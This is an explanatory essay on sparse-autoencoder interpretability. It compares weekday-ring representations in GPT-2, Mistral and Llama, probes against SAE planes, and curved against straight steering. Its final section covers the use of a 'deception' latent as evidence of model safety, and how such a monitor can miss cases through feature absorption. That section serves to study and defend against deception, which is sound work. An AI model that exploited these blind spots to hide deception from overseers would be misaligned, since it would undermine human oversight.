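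A claim about a group of latents requires the same variable, with the same relations among its values, to reappear in another run. The latents themselves may differ, since another run may divide the variable differently. Finding the same variable and relations again supports a description of the activations but leaves open whether the network uses what the group represents.

Realism about units is more plausible if a unit can be larger than a single latent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that a feature may have several dimensions. They call such a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into two features that are statistically independent or that never occur together. The ring of weekdays is a good candidate. On the invented ring, for example, if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the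 vertical one must be 0, so the coordinates aren't independent.

Engels and colleagues describe these circles as the fundamental unit of computation in certain tasks, but they acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. A circle can satisfy the definition even if the network doesn't use it for the task. GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as random guessing among the seven days would get.

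Claiming that a model lacks a feature is riskier still. SAEs trained on ordinary text tend to lack good latents for refusal, so someone who searched only one of these SAEs might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent refusal. A search by label can also miss a latent that is badly labelled.

The number of features in a catalogue is usually a setting that someone chose before training. The GPT-2 dictionary behind the weekday entries below has 24,576 latents, 32 for each of the 768 dimensions in the model's activations. There is a better case that VPD's stable count describes the network, but that count still depends on the definition of an active subcomponent.

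### A weekday latent as usually written

The entry for latent 8179 on Neuronpedia is typical.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | GPT-2 small, layer 7, in an SAE with 24,576 latents |
| Label by GPT-3.5 Turbo | "days of the week" |
| Label by GPT-4o mini | "repeated mentions of the word 'Monday'" |
| Words it promotes most | morning, afternoon, night, evening |
| Density | 0.058% |

The labels differ on whether the latent represents weekdays in general or only Monday. Neither describes the latent's effect on the output, which is to promote times of day, presumably because "Monday" often comes before "morning". A latent in Gemma 2 9B is also labelled "days of the week", but according to Neuronpedia it promotes "Wednesday", "Tuesday" and other names of days. Steering with the two latents would therefore have different effects, despite the shared label.

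Latent 8179 and at least five others from the same SAE are on a list called "Day of the Week - Spectral Clustering Experiment". According to Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo's label for two of those five is also exactly "days of the week". Its labels for the other three emphasise Thursday, Sundays and days followed by a time. The list is probably the group in which Engels and colleagues found the ring, since they used the same collection of SAEs and tried spectral clustering, a standard way of grouping similar items. But nobody could reconstruct the ring from the six labels.

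### Latents compared with probes

Engels and colleagues tested a weekday group in Mistral 7B, which answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. In the activation at the word for the day, they replaced that day's position on the ring with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. They then took the model's score for the original answer and subtracted its score for the answer that fits the new day. A negative result means the model now scores the new day's answer higher.

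They found the ring in two ways. First, they used labelled questions to fit a circular probe, which maps the five main axes of variation onto a circle. Second, they took the plane identified from a group of SAE latents in layer 8 and used the labels only to locate the days within it. They tried both methods at layer 8 and, without refitting, at nearby layers.

| Where they intervened | Probe fitted at layer 8 | SAE plane from layer 8 |
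|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | −2.58 | −2.01 |
| Layer 6 | 0.03 | −2.32 |

The probe worked slightly better in its own layer but failed two layers earlier, where the SAE plane still worked. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. The probe may also have fitted quirks of layer 8, because it could choose among five dimensions and there were only 49 questions. In either case, a whole group of latents picked out the SAE plane, so the plane's advantage doesn't support the label of any single latent.

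Other evidence is less favourable to SAEs. Neuronpedia's releases include AxBench, a steering benchmark from Stanford's NLP group whose title states that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, single latents from a trained SAE matched known concepts only slightly better than latents from a partly random one. However, Goodfire's *Research* lists an October 2025 project that put SAE probes into production at the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information. These probes are classifiers that take SAE latents as input, so SAEs and probes needn't compete.

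A researcher who already has labelled examples should fit an ordinary probe first and use the dictionary only if it adds something. Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

### One latent, a straight line or a curve

Steering with a single latent, as people are often tempted to do when it has a label, can miss the target on a ring. In the invented ring of radius 1, suppose we try to move an activation from Monday to Thursday by turning up the Thursday atom of dictionary B. At strength 1, the activation is only 0.45 from the centre, in a direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. At higher strengths it leaves the ring on the other side, and it never comes within 0.43 of Thursday, because Monday's contribution is still there. If we turn Monday down while we turn Thursday up, the activation moves in a straight line and reaches Thursday. But halfway there it is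 0.22 from the centre, far from every day of the week, whereas a path around the ring would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Bhalla and colleagues think something similar explains why steering with single latents is often ineffective or unreliable. If a latent covers only one patch of a curved shape, turning it up pushes the activation off the shape.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared curved and straight paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28. They reduced these to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They did the same with the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. When the correct answer is Friday,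 the model gives most of the remaining probability to nearby days, so the answers form a ring too.

Distances along the two rings correlated at 0.99, while straight-line distances between the activations correlated at only 0.89 with distances along the ring of answers. For the calendar months, the two correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

To test whether the shape affects behaviour, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on a path from one day to another. At each point they measured how far the model's probabilities were from the nearest point on the curve of natural answers. For two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*, the distance is

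−ln( Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) )

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If one gives Tuesday a probability of 1 and the other gives Tuesday and Wednesday 0.5 each, it is −ln √0.5, or 0.35. The table gives the total for a path, averaged over many pairs of endpoints.

| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 2.42 | 6.95 |
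| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in calendar order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle the model sometimes gave unrelated words more probability than any single day.

Some of this advantage is built in. The curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we'd expect the model to give those answers along the way. Layer 28 is also close to the end of the 32-layer model, so its activations and the model's answers can't differ much. The reverse experiment is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a path through natural answers and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an *R*² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was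 worse for ages, with an *R*² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the straight line.

The straight lines in these experiments connect averages of real activations. A single latent is a cruder tool, as the invented example shows, but we can't tell from the numbers how much worse it would do.

Other researchers have found that curvature matters. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes steering a model whose predictions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100.

 

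When the researchers pushed the model's activations in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700, the predictions were much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with adjustable curvature, curved steering worked better than straight steering when the curvature was high, and straight steering broke down completely beyond a certain point. For a concept that lies on a nearly straight line, a single direction may be good enough.

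### The weekday entry rewritten

A structural realist would write the entry about the group and the ring. The table lists the claims that the evidence supports for three models. "Open" again means that none of the studies discussed here reports a result.

| Field | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Mistral 7B, layer 8 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Latents with similar decoder vectors | Latents with similar decoder vectors | Many latents, which differ between SAEs |
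| Relation | Days in calendar order around a circle | Days in calendar order around a circle | Days in calendar order around a circle |
| Dictionaries | One, with 24,576 latents | One | Five designs, two sizes (32,768 and 65,536 latents) and three levels of sparsity |
| Recurrence across seeds | Open | Open | Open |
| Second method | Open | Circular probe | Main axes of variation in the activations |
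| Intervention | Open | Replacing the day's position changes the answer | Moving from one day's average to the next changes the answer smoothly |
| Known failures | Near chance on weekday questions | Wrong on 18 of 49 questions | Adds days as numbers, without moving around the ring |

No model has a result in every row. Mistral has the best single record, because Engels and colleagues found the group, checked it with a probe and intervened on it in the same layer. They also tested points inside and outside the circle and found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. In a later layer, phrases such as "very early on Monday" were shifted towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, so the ring also has a sensible place for times between the seven days. Written out, an entry for Mistral might read:

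> A group of latents in this SAE represents the day named in the text as a position on a ring of days in calendar order. A probe trained on labelled questions also finds a ring. Replacing the position with another day's changes the model's answers accordingly. Whether the ring recurs with other seeds and dictionary sizes has not been tested. The interventions do not establish that the model calculates by moving around the ring.

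This description is longer than "days of the week", but readers can see from it which uses are safe. They could use the group to detect or change the day in a question, but they shouldn't cite it as an explanation of how the model does calendar arithmetic, especially since Llama turned out to use ordinary addition.

### When a simple label is enough

Most users of a catalogue don't need a structural entry. If a latent detects personal information reliably on new data, a company can use it as a filter whether or not the latent is a real part of the model. Groups are also harder to find and search for than single latents, so it would be unreasonable to expect a structural entry for each of 50 million vectors.

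Some units may deserve stronger entries than a structural realist would allow. Many latents recur across seeds, and these account for most of the signal. A catalogue could report, for each latent, how many of nine training runs produced a close match. Finding a latent in all nine would be stronger evidence that it is part of the model than finding it in only one. The catalogue should list this number beside the label's score, because a latent can do well on one and badly on the other, as the latent for country names in Supreme Court citations does.

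More is at stake when someone uses an entry as evidence of safety. The collections on Neuronpedia already include one called "Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models". Suppose a developer reports that a latent labelled "deception" stayed inactive throughout an evaluation, and concludes that the model wasn't deceptive. This inference requires a known miss rate, but not realism. If the latent had been active on all 300 deceptive transcripts in an earlier test, the developer could be fairly confident that it misses less than 1% of such cases, because a latent that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time.

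That estimate holds only for transcripts like those in the test. Because of feature absorption, a more specific latent may activate in place of the general one on some kinds of deception. To claim that the model has no representation of deception at all, the developer would need a complete dictionary, which nobody has. A more modest safeguard is to run an ordinary probe for deception alongside the latent and have someone read the transcripts where only one of them detects deception.
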